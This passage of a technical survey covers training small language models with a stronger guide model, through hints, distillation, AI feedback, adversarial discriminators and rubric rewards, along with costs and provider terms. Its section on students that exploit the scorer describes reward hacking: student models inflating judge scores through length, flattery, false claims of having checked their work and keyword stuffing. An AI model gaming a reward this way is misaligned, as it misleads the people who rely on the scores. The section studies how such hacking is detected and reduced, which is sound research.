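The results were less encouraging for an 8-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained this model on physics problems it almost never solved and supplied the missing physical setup in five ways, including hints and a guide's derivations. The help changed the model during training but produced no demonstrable gain over plain reinforcement learning on new problems. The experiment was small, so it may have missed a modest gain.

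The same study examined two released models trained with hints, QuestA and KnowRL. For each, it took the trained model's score on problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts, then subtracted the starting model's score on problems that the trained model failed in all eight. The difference was at most 1.8 percentage points. Hints may add less when a model has already learned long reasoning from a stronger one.

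### A direct comparison

*PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) compared several of these methods. The guide was Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The student was Qwen3-1.7B for three kinds of grid puzzle and Qwen3-4B for mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without help.

| Training | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu | New hard mathematics | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
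| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 49.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 49.7 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 39.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 49.2 |
| LUFFY | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 46.9 |
| POPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 46.6 |
| KDRL | 41.7 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 17.1 | 43.4 |
| PIVOT | 72.9 | 25.4 | 8.4 | 23.1 | 52.1 |

On the puzzles, POPE's students learned nothing they could use without hints. Openings from correct solutions made little difference on Survo, so bad hints weren't the cause. Training rewards improved once the student also trained to reproduce the opening. Practising the last steps of a puzzle evidently doesn't teach a student to write the first steps if it can't already. On the new hard mathematics problems, a few of which the student could already solve before training, POPE came second to PIVOT. But on AIME 2025, its student scored slightly below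 the untrained model.

LUFFY's failure on the puzzles is harder to explain. Yang and colleagues suggest that a guide's complete solutions are too unlike the student's own writing for the student to learn from. But on the same puzzles, copying such solutions before reinforcement learning worked far better than LUFFY, which suggests that LUFFY's way of weighting the solutions was at least part of the problem.

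In PIVOT, the guide corrects two of every eight answers. The student writes the first 512 tokens of these answers, the guide continues for up to 4,096 tokens on the puzzles, correcting mistakes as it goes, and the student finishes. A checker scores all eight answers, and the student also trains to match the guide's token probabilities within the corrections. Starting from the student's attempt worked better than starting from the guide's, raising the Minesweeper score from 14.8% to 19.3% in one version of PIVOT.

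PIVOT's matching step needs a white-box guide. So does KDRL, which combines GRPO with matching the guide's probabilities throughout the student's own answers. A black-box guide could still write PIVOT's corrections, and the student could learn from their text through ordinary supervised training, as UFT does with its hints. The comparison doesn't include this version.

Wang and colleagues also keep the guide close to the student, by having the two models choose an answer's tokens together when all attempts fail. Only the guide is given a correct solution, and each token must be on both models' shortlists. Suppose the student gives "great", "slow" and "long" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the guide rules out "long". The student then picks "great" or "slow" in its usual ratio of 2 to 5. This produced a correct answer for up to 80% of the groups in which every attempt had failed. The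 trainer knows the exact probability of each choice, so it can apply the importance weighting that LUFFY only approximates. But the shortlists require the guide's token probabilities and a shared vocabulary.

### Following the guide only where it helps

All these methods assume that the guide's next step is a good one for the student. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues tested this in *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026). They took 512 answers by the student, Qwen3-1.7B, replaced one token in each with the token a stronger guide preferred, and had the student finish the answer. Replacing the token where the two models disagreed most made a wrong answer right in 9.6% of cases and a right answer wrong in 9.8%. The guide may choose a step from which it could solve the problem but the student can't.

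Their method, Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation or AOPD, weights each of the guide's suggestions by its value to the student. At every point in the student's own answers, it maximises

$$\sum_a g(a \mid s)\, A^{\text{student}}(s,a)\, \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where the advantage assumes that the student will finish the text. In the earlier film-review example, the guide writes "great", "slow" and "long" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the student's advantages are +0.46, −0.04 and −0.24. The products are about +0.28, −0.01 and −0.05. AOPD therefore encourages "great" and discourages the other two, including "slow", which AggreVaTeD would encourage.

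Measuring these advantages directly would mean trying each suggestion and having the student finish the text many times. AOPD estimates the sum from the student's ordinary answers instead. For an answer of $H$ tokens with reward $R$, it uses

$$\frac{R-b}{H}\sum_t \Big[ w_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_a g(a \mid s_t) \log \pi(a \mid s_t) \Big]$$

Here $b$ is the average reward of the other answers in the group, and $w_t$ is the guide's probability of the token divided by the probability the student gave it when writing the answer. If the answer's reward is above $b$, training favours the tokens the student wrote over the guide's alternatives, especially tokens to which the guide also gives a high probability. If the reward is below $b$, training favours the alternatives. The method caps $w_t$ at 4 so that a few rare tokens can't dominate.

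The formula needs the guide's probability for every token in a shared vocabulary at every point in the student's text, which a black box can't supply. A trainer with a black-box guide could repeat the single-token test, but each suggestion would require a query and at least one new ending from the student.

AOPD also doesn't help with groups in which every attempt fails, because $R$ and $b$ are then both zero, which makes the whole expression zero. AOPD is useful when the student succeeds some of the time and the guide's advice is mixed, as in the main experiment, where Qwen3-1.7B solved 57% of the held-out problems before training.

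| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Held-out problems | AIME 2024 | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 22.3% | 10.6% |
| Matching the guide everywhere | 73.2% | 32.1% | 16.0% |
| AOPD | 78.4% | 35.0% | 15.8% |

Most of the improvement on the two contests came from matching the guide, and weighting its advice added at most three points. In programming, AOPD led on one benchmark and trailed slightly on another. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that a small enough AOPD update never lowers the student's average reward, whereas matching the guide can lower it even when the guide is stronger than the student. The proof assumes that the student's probabilities can be adjusted freely, which isn't true of a small network.

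### Agents that act instead of writing

A language model can also guide a small network that plays a game or controls a robot rather than producing text. The network chooses among a few actions, such as "turn left" or "pick up the key", and the guide recommends one after reading a description of the situation. With so few actions, using a black-box guide is less limiting, because the trainer can estimate the probability of each action by repeating the query. If the guide recommends picking up the key in 14 of 20 queries, the estimate for that action is 0.7.

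*Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a study of agents for computer-network security, notes that an agent trained from scratch inevitably makes poor decisions at first. A pretrained language model can advise it without any need to train a separate expert. The study describes a loss that combines this advice with the agent's own experience:

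$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathcal{H}\big(g(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the PPO loss. The second measures how far the agent's choices depart from the guide's, averaged over the situations the agent reaches, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the guide always names a single action, a natural measure of the departure is the negative log of the probability the agent gives that action.

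If $\lambda$ stays high, the agent also keeps the guide's mistakes. Suppose the guide always recommends an action that earns 0.2, while another action earns 1. An agent that takes the guide's action with probability $p$ earns $1 - 0.8p$ on average. If we add $\lambda \log p$ to reward agreement with the guide, the total is highest at $p = \lambda/0.8$, up to a maximum of $p = 1$.

| Weight on agreement, $\lambda$ | How often the agent follows the guide | Average reward |
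|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 0.08 | 10% | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

Trainers therefore start with a high weight, while the agent is untrained, and reduce it as the agent gains experience. Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents* and report that their agents later surpassed the guide at the target tasks.

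Reducing the weight on a fixed schedule treats all advice alike, although a guide may be right about doors and wrong about keys. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) uses entropy to make guidance selective when the guide is an imperfect model that interprets both images and text. Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread. For four possible moves, it is 2 bits if all are equally likely and zero if one is certain. High entropy in the agent's action probabilities suggests that it needs advice, while high entropy in the guide's suggests that the advice is unreliable.

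A guide can also be consistently wrong, in which case its entropy is low. Sabbaghi and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that use the guide's uncertainty to decide when to trust it. They argue that uncertainty is only a proxy for the guide's effect on the student's reward. In a game or a simulator, the trainer can measure that effect by restarting from the same position with and without the guide's move, but this is rarely possible with a physical robot.

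## Scoring the student's answers with the guide's help

For tasks without a checker, such as advice on how to word an apology, the simplest way to build a reward is to ask the guide which answers are better.

### Ratings and rankings from the guide

*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF, replaces human judges with a language model. The trainer shows the guide a prompt $x$ with two answers and asks which is better. A reward model $r$ learns to predict these verdicts by minimising

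$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer the guide preferred and $y^-$ is the other one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the reward model predicts that the guide will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. The student then trains on $r$ by reinforcement learning.

DPO uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the student has become to write it:

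$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the student at the start of this stage and $\beta$ is a constant. Lowering the loss makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

The verdicts can be unreliable. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that rating each answer separately and ranking the pair gave conflicting results in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI judges. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) notes that the order of the answers easily sways AI judges, so it has the judge write its own answer first and use that as a reference when criticising the others.

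Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether feedback caused the gains that others had reported. Developers of popular open models at the time first trained them on answers from GPT-3.5, then on judgments from the stronger GPT-4. The improvement in the second stage might have come from the feedback or from the switch to a better model.

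To separate the two, the team trained several base models on the same prompts in different ways. In the usual setup, the student first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. Another student learned only by imitating GPT-4's answers, using all the prompts. GPT-4 also judged the resulting models on 805 instructions, and its role as judge should have favoured the students trained on its preferences.

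Feedback gave better results than copying GPT-3.5's answers, by more than ten percentage points in some cases. But copying GPT-4's answers worked as well as feedback or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and gave the verdicts, the verdicts added little or nothing. The results were similar when Anthropic's Claude did both.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with an artificial task that has 100 possible answers. The guide's typical answer ranks around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback moves the student towards the best answers it already writes, but these are still worse than what the guide usually writes, so the student improves more by copying the guide. Feedback could work better than copying if the student sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile.

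They don't extend this conclusion to human feedback. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Comparing two answers can take a language model more compute than writing one, because the model has to read both candidates.

Most later studies of black-box guides have included the comparison that Sharma and colleagues found missing, using the same guide to write the answers the student copies and to provide the reward. Their results are more favourable to scoring, although how much it helps depends heavily on the task and the judge.

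### A model that learns to recognise the guide's answers

Ye and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, introduced *generative adversarial distillation*, or GAD, in November 2025. The guide answers each prompt once, before training, and gives no verdicts. The *discriminator*, the model that learns to tell the guide's answers from the student's, starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score $D$. The two train against each other on

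$$\max_{\text{student}}\ \min_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{guide}}) - D(y_{\text{student}})\big)\big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with the guide's answer always the preferred one. If the guide's answer scores 2 and the student's scores 0, the loss is 0.13. If the student learns to write answers that score 1.5, the loss rises to 0.47. Further training then lowers the loss again as the discriminator learns to detect other differences between the two models' answers. The student trains with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and $D$ as the reward.

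While the student warms up by copying the guide's answers, the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart. Both the student and the discriminator need this stage. In a test with a student of 7 billion parameters, the full method scored 50.8. The score fell to 49.7 without the student's warm-up and to 49.0 without the discriminator's, slightly below the 49.2 from copying alone. Without a warm-up, the student's answers are too easy to recognise, and an untrained discriminator gives the student little useful feedback. A larger discriminator didn't help.

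The discriminator must also keep learning. Ye and colleagues trained one on a student's answers, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the guide's. The student had learned to write longer answers because they scored higher, and the frozen discriminator couldn't adapt. When the discriminator continued to train, they saw no collapse of this kind over thousands of steps.

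The main experiment used GPT-5-Chat as the guide and 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The students were five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To grade them, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and then scored the reference and the student's answer from 1 to 10. The reported figure is the student's share of the two scores, so 50 means a tie with GPT-4o. These are the results for the largest student:

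| | Score on LMSYS-Chat | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| Student after copying | 50.6 | 319 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 439 |
| Guide (GPT-5-Chat) | 51.7 | 329 |

The scale is very narrow. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, a score of 50.0 means the student also gets 8, and 52.1 means it gets about 8.7. Before any training, the student was level with GPT-4o and only 1.7 points below the guide, so closing that gap doesn't mean the student has acquired most of what GPT-5-Chat can do.

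The GAD student's answers were also a third longer than the guide's. They had grown by 36% from the student's original length, although Ye and colleagues describe GAD as preserving that length. GPT-4o was instructed to reward detail, so some of the gain may come from length. For each method, the team reported the saved model with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers weren't too long, which tends to inflate every method's score.

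Other evidence supports GAD more directly. In almost all comparisons with the untrained student and the student trained by copying, human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the other student's less than 30% of the time. GAD also improved scores on three sets of prompts from other sources, while copying improved them little or lowered them.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* repeated the method with smaller students and shows that a small difference in average score can hide a large difference in how often a model beats the reference answer. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the guide, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.2 and a GAD student of 3 billion parameters scored 48.4, but the guide beat the reference on 53% of prompts and the student on only 25%. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the guide scored 66.1 and the student 56.4. Under this judge, GAD scored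 slightly higher on average than copying but beat the reference less often (50% of prompts against 55%).

### What the discriminator's score measures

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal discriminator's score for an answer is

$$D(x,y) = \log \frac{g(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $g$ is the guide's probability of the answer, $\pi$ is the student's, and $c(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt. Suppose the guide opens 80% of its film reviews with a one-line verdict and the student does so in 20%. Leaving out the constant, and if the reviews are otherwise alike, one that opens this way scores $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about +1.4, and any other scores about −1.4. The difference shrinks as the student picks up the habit and vanishes when both models do it equally often.

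The reward therefore measures resemblance to the guide and does not depend on whether the one-line verdict makes a review better. A strong guide also differs from a weak student in accuracy, so the student can improve in substance too. But style is easier to learn, as the early copies of ChatGPT showed.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* reports results for a student of 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same kind of conversations, only 3.4% of which involved mathematics. GAD raised the student's judged score for conversation from 41.9 to 46.1 but lowered its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of problems with known answers, from 46.4% to 44.0%. Copying lowered accuracy more, to 39.8%.

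Another weakness of the discriminator is that it is trained to compare the guide's answers with the student's, whereas GRPO needs to compare the student's answers with each other. Suppose the guide's answer scores 2. If two student answers both score 0, the discriminator's average loss is 0.13. If they score 1 and −1, the loss rises to 0.18, even though GRPO can learn only from scores that differ. For a given average student score, the loss is always lowest when all the student's answers get the same score.

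In about 8.5% of groups during GAD training, the discriminator gave all eight answers nearly the same score. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it turns small discriminator errors in these groups into large advantages. The study addresses this by penalising the discriminator when a group's scores don't roughly follow a bell curve, then widening the larger gaps between scores before GRPO uses them. The 3-billion-parameter student's score rose from 48.4 to 50.2, and its average answer length fell from 438 tokens to 328, almost exactly the guide's average. The smaller student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 49.6%, above where it started.

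Ma and colleagues address a different problem. The discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers, so it can lose the ability to detect a fault that the student has stopped showing but may show again. They draw half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, while the student still trains only on new answers. They tested this with GPT-5-Chat's answers and three judges. The scores below are averages over four sets of prompts.

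| Student | Judge | Before training | Copying | GAD | GAD with older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

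Standard GAD beat copying in every row, but its margin for the Qwen student was only 0.5 points under one judge and 0.1 under another. The older answers added one to two points throughout. The judges agree much more on the order of the methods than on the size of the differences.

### A fixed set of comparisons

GAD takes a lot of computation, because the trainer must run and update two models while the student keeps writing new answers. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. *SODA*, published in April 2026, removes the discriminator and most of the new answers.

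The student answers every training prompt once, before any training. The trainer pairs each answer with the guide's answer to the same prompt and labels the guide's as preferred. No judge checks the label, because a frontier model's answer is nearly always better than a small model's. The student then trains to imitate the guide's answers as a warm-up, and after that trains on the pairs with DPO. If the student tends to invent film titles, its stored answers will contain invented titles, and DPO makes it less likely to write them. *SODA* calls this semi-on-policy, because the rejected answers come from the student's version from before training.

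For a 7-billion-parameter student on eight H100s, *SODA* reports about 4 hours of training, compared with 40 for GAD, and 36.6 gigabytes of memory per processor instead of 50.4. The scores on LMSYS-Chat, with GPT-4o as the judge, were also slightly higher:

| Student | Before training | Copying | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
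| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Only the last column comes from new experiments. The others repeat the figures of Ye and colleagues, whose students sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.8. SODA's students always chose the most likely token. That difference could shift scores by a point, and SODA's average lead over GAD across all the test sets is 0.9 points, so the evidence that SODA saves time is much stronger than the evidence that it improves quality.

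The tests within *SODA* are easier to interpret because they all used the same procedure. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 49.2 when the rejected answers were its own, 48.0 when they came from another small model, and 47.7 when they were deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini. So it helps to show the student its own faults rather than faults in general.

Replacing the stored answers with new ones partway through training made the results worse (the score was 48.5 or 47.8, depending on the timing). The improved student's answers were closer to the guide's in quality, so the label "preferred" carried less information. For the same reason, *SODA* doesn't recommend the method for students of around 72 billion parameters or more, whose first answers may already rival the guide's. Like GAD's discriminator, the labels also don't indicate why the guide's answer is better, so a student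 trained with DPO may learn its layout as readily as its accuracy.

### Criteria written by the guide

A list of criteria makes the reasons explicit. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, from May 2026, calls its method ROPD, for "rubric-based on-policy distillation". A *rubric* is a marking scheme, and ROPD writes a new one for each prompt:

1. The guide writes four answers and the student writes eight.
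2. The guide reads all twelve and writes 4 to 12 criteria, aimed at things its own answers usually do and the student's usually don't. Each criterion gets a weight from 1 to 5.
3. In a separate request, the guide marks each student answer as meeting or failing each criterion. It sees neither its own answers nor any sign of who wrote the one it is marking.
4. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. The student trains on it with GRPO.

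In one published example, the problem is to find when $n^3 + 3n^2 + 2n + 1$ is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the first three terms sum to $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, so the whole expression is odd. One student answer had the right factorisation but no general proof. It met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, so its reward was 0.77. Another contained a made-up derivation and a guess of 337, and received 5 of 22 points, or 0.23. When the guide gave each answer a single overall score instead, the results were 0.70 and 0.55.

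The wider gap matters less than it seems because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. If these two answers made up the whole group, their advantages would be +1 and −1 with either method. A wide gap does help by making a small marking error less likely to reverse the answers' order.

The main experiment used GPT-5.2 as the guide, Qwen3-4B as the student, and about 17,000 math problems for training. The table shows the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 when it answers directly and when it is prompted to reason step by step first.

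| Source of the reward | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.2% | 70.4% |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5% | 70.7% |
| Overall score from the guide | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Rubrics | 65.0% | 75.4% |

The 41-point gain in the first column is less impressive given the second column, where the untrained student could already solve 70% of the problems when prompted to reason. Much of the training probably taught it to use this ability without the prompt. A Gemma student that started at 6.7% reached only 10.0% with rubrics. GAD hardly helped, perhaps because the discriminator could tell a weak solution from the guide's so easily that it learned little about which of the student's solutions were better.

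A simple overall score from the guide achieved most of what rubrics did. When the student answered directly, rubrics led by only 2.5 points, less than one of the contest's 30 problems, although they also led on the other six tests. How the guide writes the rubric matters more. When the guide based the rubric on one of its own answers instead of four, the student scored only 47.1%, compared with 60.8% when the rubric was based on the question alone. A rubric based on a single solution can penalise a student for using another valid method.

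With an open-weight guide, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rubrics raised the student to 63.3%, while copying raised it to only 26.7%. This seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, but copying may have done unusually badly in this study. The Alibaba students described earlier scored above 80% on the same contest after copying, though they began from a different version of the model. The study also doesn't report a student trained with an ordinary answer checker, which could have been used for these problems and would show how much the guide's judgement adds.

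*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* also measured how well rubric scores track correctness by comparing right and wrong answers from ROPD students. The rubric scored the right answer higher about 90% of the time. The guide's probability for the text was higher for the right answer only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. That low figure is specific to ROPD students, since on the untrained student's answers it was 66%, compared with 86% for rubrics.

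The whole procedure cost about $1,500 in requests to the guide, which has to write new rubrics and score new answers throughout training. GAD and SODA need the guide only once, to answer the prompts.

### Students that exploit the scorer

A student trained on a judge's score learns whatever raises the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes that score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases it lists include favoring long answers, flattery and claims of correctness. Suppose an answer has a true quality of 0.6 and ends with a confident claim to have checked everything, which adds 0.2 to its score. The total of 0.8 beats a plain answer with a true quality of 0.7, so training reinforces the claim along with the rest of the text.

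Rubrics don't prevent this, because a model still decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which students added wordy evaluations of their own answers to fool the marker, and the researchers added criteria against this. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that students' answers can meet a rubric's criteria while their overall quality falls, and tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts.

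*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second judge to detect the problem. It trained students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific rubrics, then had both the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge grade their answers to new kinds of questions. The students learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Removing a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step narrowed the gap between the two judges' scores and raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. A trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward less often when that criterion is frequently missing.

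*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* found exploitation, such as stuffing an answer with keywords, in fewer than 2% of its students' answers. It attributes this low rate to a heavily weighted criterion, included in every rubric, that checks the final answer. But in the published example, that criterion requires only an explicit final answer, and the invented solution met it. The mathematics results avoid this problem because the contests have official answers. The conversation scores for GAD and SODA have no official answers to check against and come from AI judges, apart from the human comparisons for GAD.

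A second judge can reveal the first judge's bias only if it doesn't have the same bias. In ROPD, the guide produces its own answers, the criteria and the marks, so if it is wrong about a medical treatment, all three may contain the same mistake. The student then earns a high reward for repeating the mistake, and only a source outside the guide, such as a clinician or a verified answer, can expose it.

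## What guidance costs and what providers allow

The settings that Chang and colleagues list for their 2023 experiments are enough to calculate how often a live guide has to generate text. The film-review run had 128,000 training steps and 48-token continuations. A step is almost certainly one token, because the paper treats every token as a separate decision. The CommonGen settings fit this reading, because one update takes 663,552 steps, which at 20 tokens per sentence is about 33,200 sentences, close to one for each of the 32,651 training prompts. The film-review run therefore produced about 2,700 continuations, and a full CommonGen run about 3.3 million.

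The guide begins a fifth of these texts in PPO++ and finishes all of them in AggreVaTeD. The table compares both with a stored set of 200,000 answers, the number that GAD needs from its guide. It assumes that those answers average 329 tokens, as GPT-5-Chat's did in GAD's tests, and uses an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens written. At $20, every figure in the last column would double.

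| Help from the guide | Requests | Tokens written, at most | Cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, PPO++ | 530 | 26,000 | $0.26 |
| Film reviews, AggreVaTeD | 2,700 | 128,000 | $1.28 |
| CommonGen, PPO++ | 660,000 | 13 million | $130 |
| CommonGen, AggreVaTeD | 3.3 million | 66 million | $660 |
| Stored set of answers | 200,000 | 66 million | $660 |

These figures exclude the charge for reading each prompt and the openings that AggreVaTeD's guide also writes for some texts. GPT-3 guided only the film reviews, so the CommonGen rows show what a commercial guide would have had to supply. At this price, using five random seeds instead of one in the GPT-3 experiment would have added about five dollars per method.

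On CommonGen, a live guide would write as much text as the stored set contains, even though no sentence is longer than 20 tokens. Reasoning tasks need far longer endings. PIVOT, described earlier, lets its guide write up to 4,096 tokens at a time. If each of the 3.3 million CommonGen endings were that long, they would total 13.6 billion tokens and cost about $136,000.

A trainer can also reuse a stored set for the next student, seed or setting. The trainer can't reuse AggreVaTeD's endings this way, because each one completes a particular student's opening. Each AggreVaTeD request must also include the student's unfinished text, which the provider charges to read. PPO++ avoids most of this expense because its guide starts from the original prompt and can write the openings in advance.

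Live guidance also takes time. If a provider accepts 1,000 requests a minute, the roughly 33,000 endings needed for one CommonGen update under AggreVaTeD take about 33 minutes, and 100 updates take about 55 hours. The trainer can't request endings for the next update early, because their openings don't exist until the student has finished the current one. The processors that train the student may sit idle during the wait. With film reviews, an update needs only 27 endings, which the trainer can request all at once.

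If the provider changes the model during training, it disrupts live guidance more than it disrupts training on stored answers. If the guide is replaced after update 40, AggreVaTeD's value model still makes predictions for the old guide, although the new one now writes the endings. If the provider withdraws the guide, a live run has to stop and nobody can repeat it exactly, while training on stored answers can continue.

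### What the returned text leaves out

A trainer could estimate the token probabilities that a black box withholds by asking for the same next token many times. To estimate a probability $p$ with a standard error of $e$, the number of requests needed is

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

If the guide writes "great" after "The film was" 60% of the time, estimating that probability with a standard error of five percentage points takes 96 requests. The film-review run had 128,000 positions, so doing this at every position would take about 12 million requests instead of 2,700. The estimates would still be poor for rare tokens, because a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has only a 9% chance of appearing in 96 requests. Methods that match the guide's probabilities are therefore impractical, and a student with a different tokenizer would have trouble using those probabilities anyway.

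Companies also typically hide the full reasoning trace of their commercial reasoning models from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. OpenAI shows a summary instead, so a student model can be trained on the summary and the final answer but not on the full trace.

OpenAI measured how much this weakens a student and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. The guide, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, carried out programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two students started as the same model. One trained on the summaries that users see and the other on the full traces. Both then trained briefly with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The figures below, in percent, come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*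 (2026). The reasoning limit is a weighted count of the tokens the student may write. ExploitBench tests how well a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test.

| Test and stage | Reasoning limit | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, after copying | Largest | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after copying | Largest | 1.5 | 13.3 |
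| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |

Full traces clearly helped when the student had room to reason at length. They hurt in the last row, probably because a student trained on full traces learns to write long working, and a tight limit cuts it off before it reaches an answer. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) similarly reports that the advantage after reinforcement learning held at higher limits.

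Reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro and narrowed the gap between the students from 11.8 points to 7.8. On ExploitBench, the gap grew from 6.4 points to 9.8. OpenAI used only one starting model in this test and says it is still testing other students and training procedures. It also has a commercial interest in showing that hidden traces are worth protecting.

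Many of the best results from copying came from guides whose reasoning traces the trainer could read, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. A student may learn less from a commercial guide that returns only a summary of its reasoning.

### What customers may do with the text

OpenAI's *business terms* forbid customers, with some exceptions, from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI added more detailed rules in its *Usage policies* (2026). Anyone building a substitute for an OpenAI model may not use OpenAI's models or their output to write training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban also covers people who do this work for someone else without training a model themselves. A separate rule forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning.

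These rules apply to all four uses of a guide, from supplying answers for the small model to copy to helping with scoring. Whether a project is allowed therefore depends largely on what counts as a substitute. GPT-2 trained to write cheerful film reviews hardly competes with GPT-6. But a company that trains a small model to summarise its documents, so that it can stop paying OpenAI for that work, has replaced an OpenAI model for that job. It would need advice on the contract before collecting any data.

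Other providers have similar restrictions. Anthropic's terms limit the use of its models' output to build competitors, as Reuters noted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini interface barred customers from using the service to develop competing models.

Some providers sell distillation as a service. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions OpenAI's tools for business customers who want custom-trained versions of its models. The student is then one of the provider's own models, so the customer can't keep it as an independent model. The provider can also withdraw the service, as OpenAI did with the one used in the GPT-4.1 experiments.

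The main alternative is a guide with published weights. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or when the guide has a permissive licence. Licences differ, so publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself authorise distillation from it. As an example, CNAS cites the Allen Institute for AI, which used distillation in developing its open model Olmo 3.

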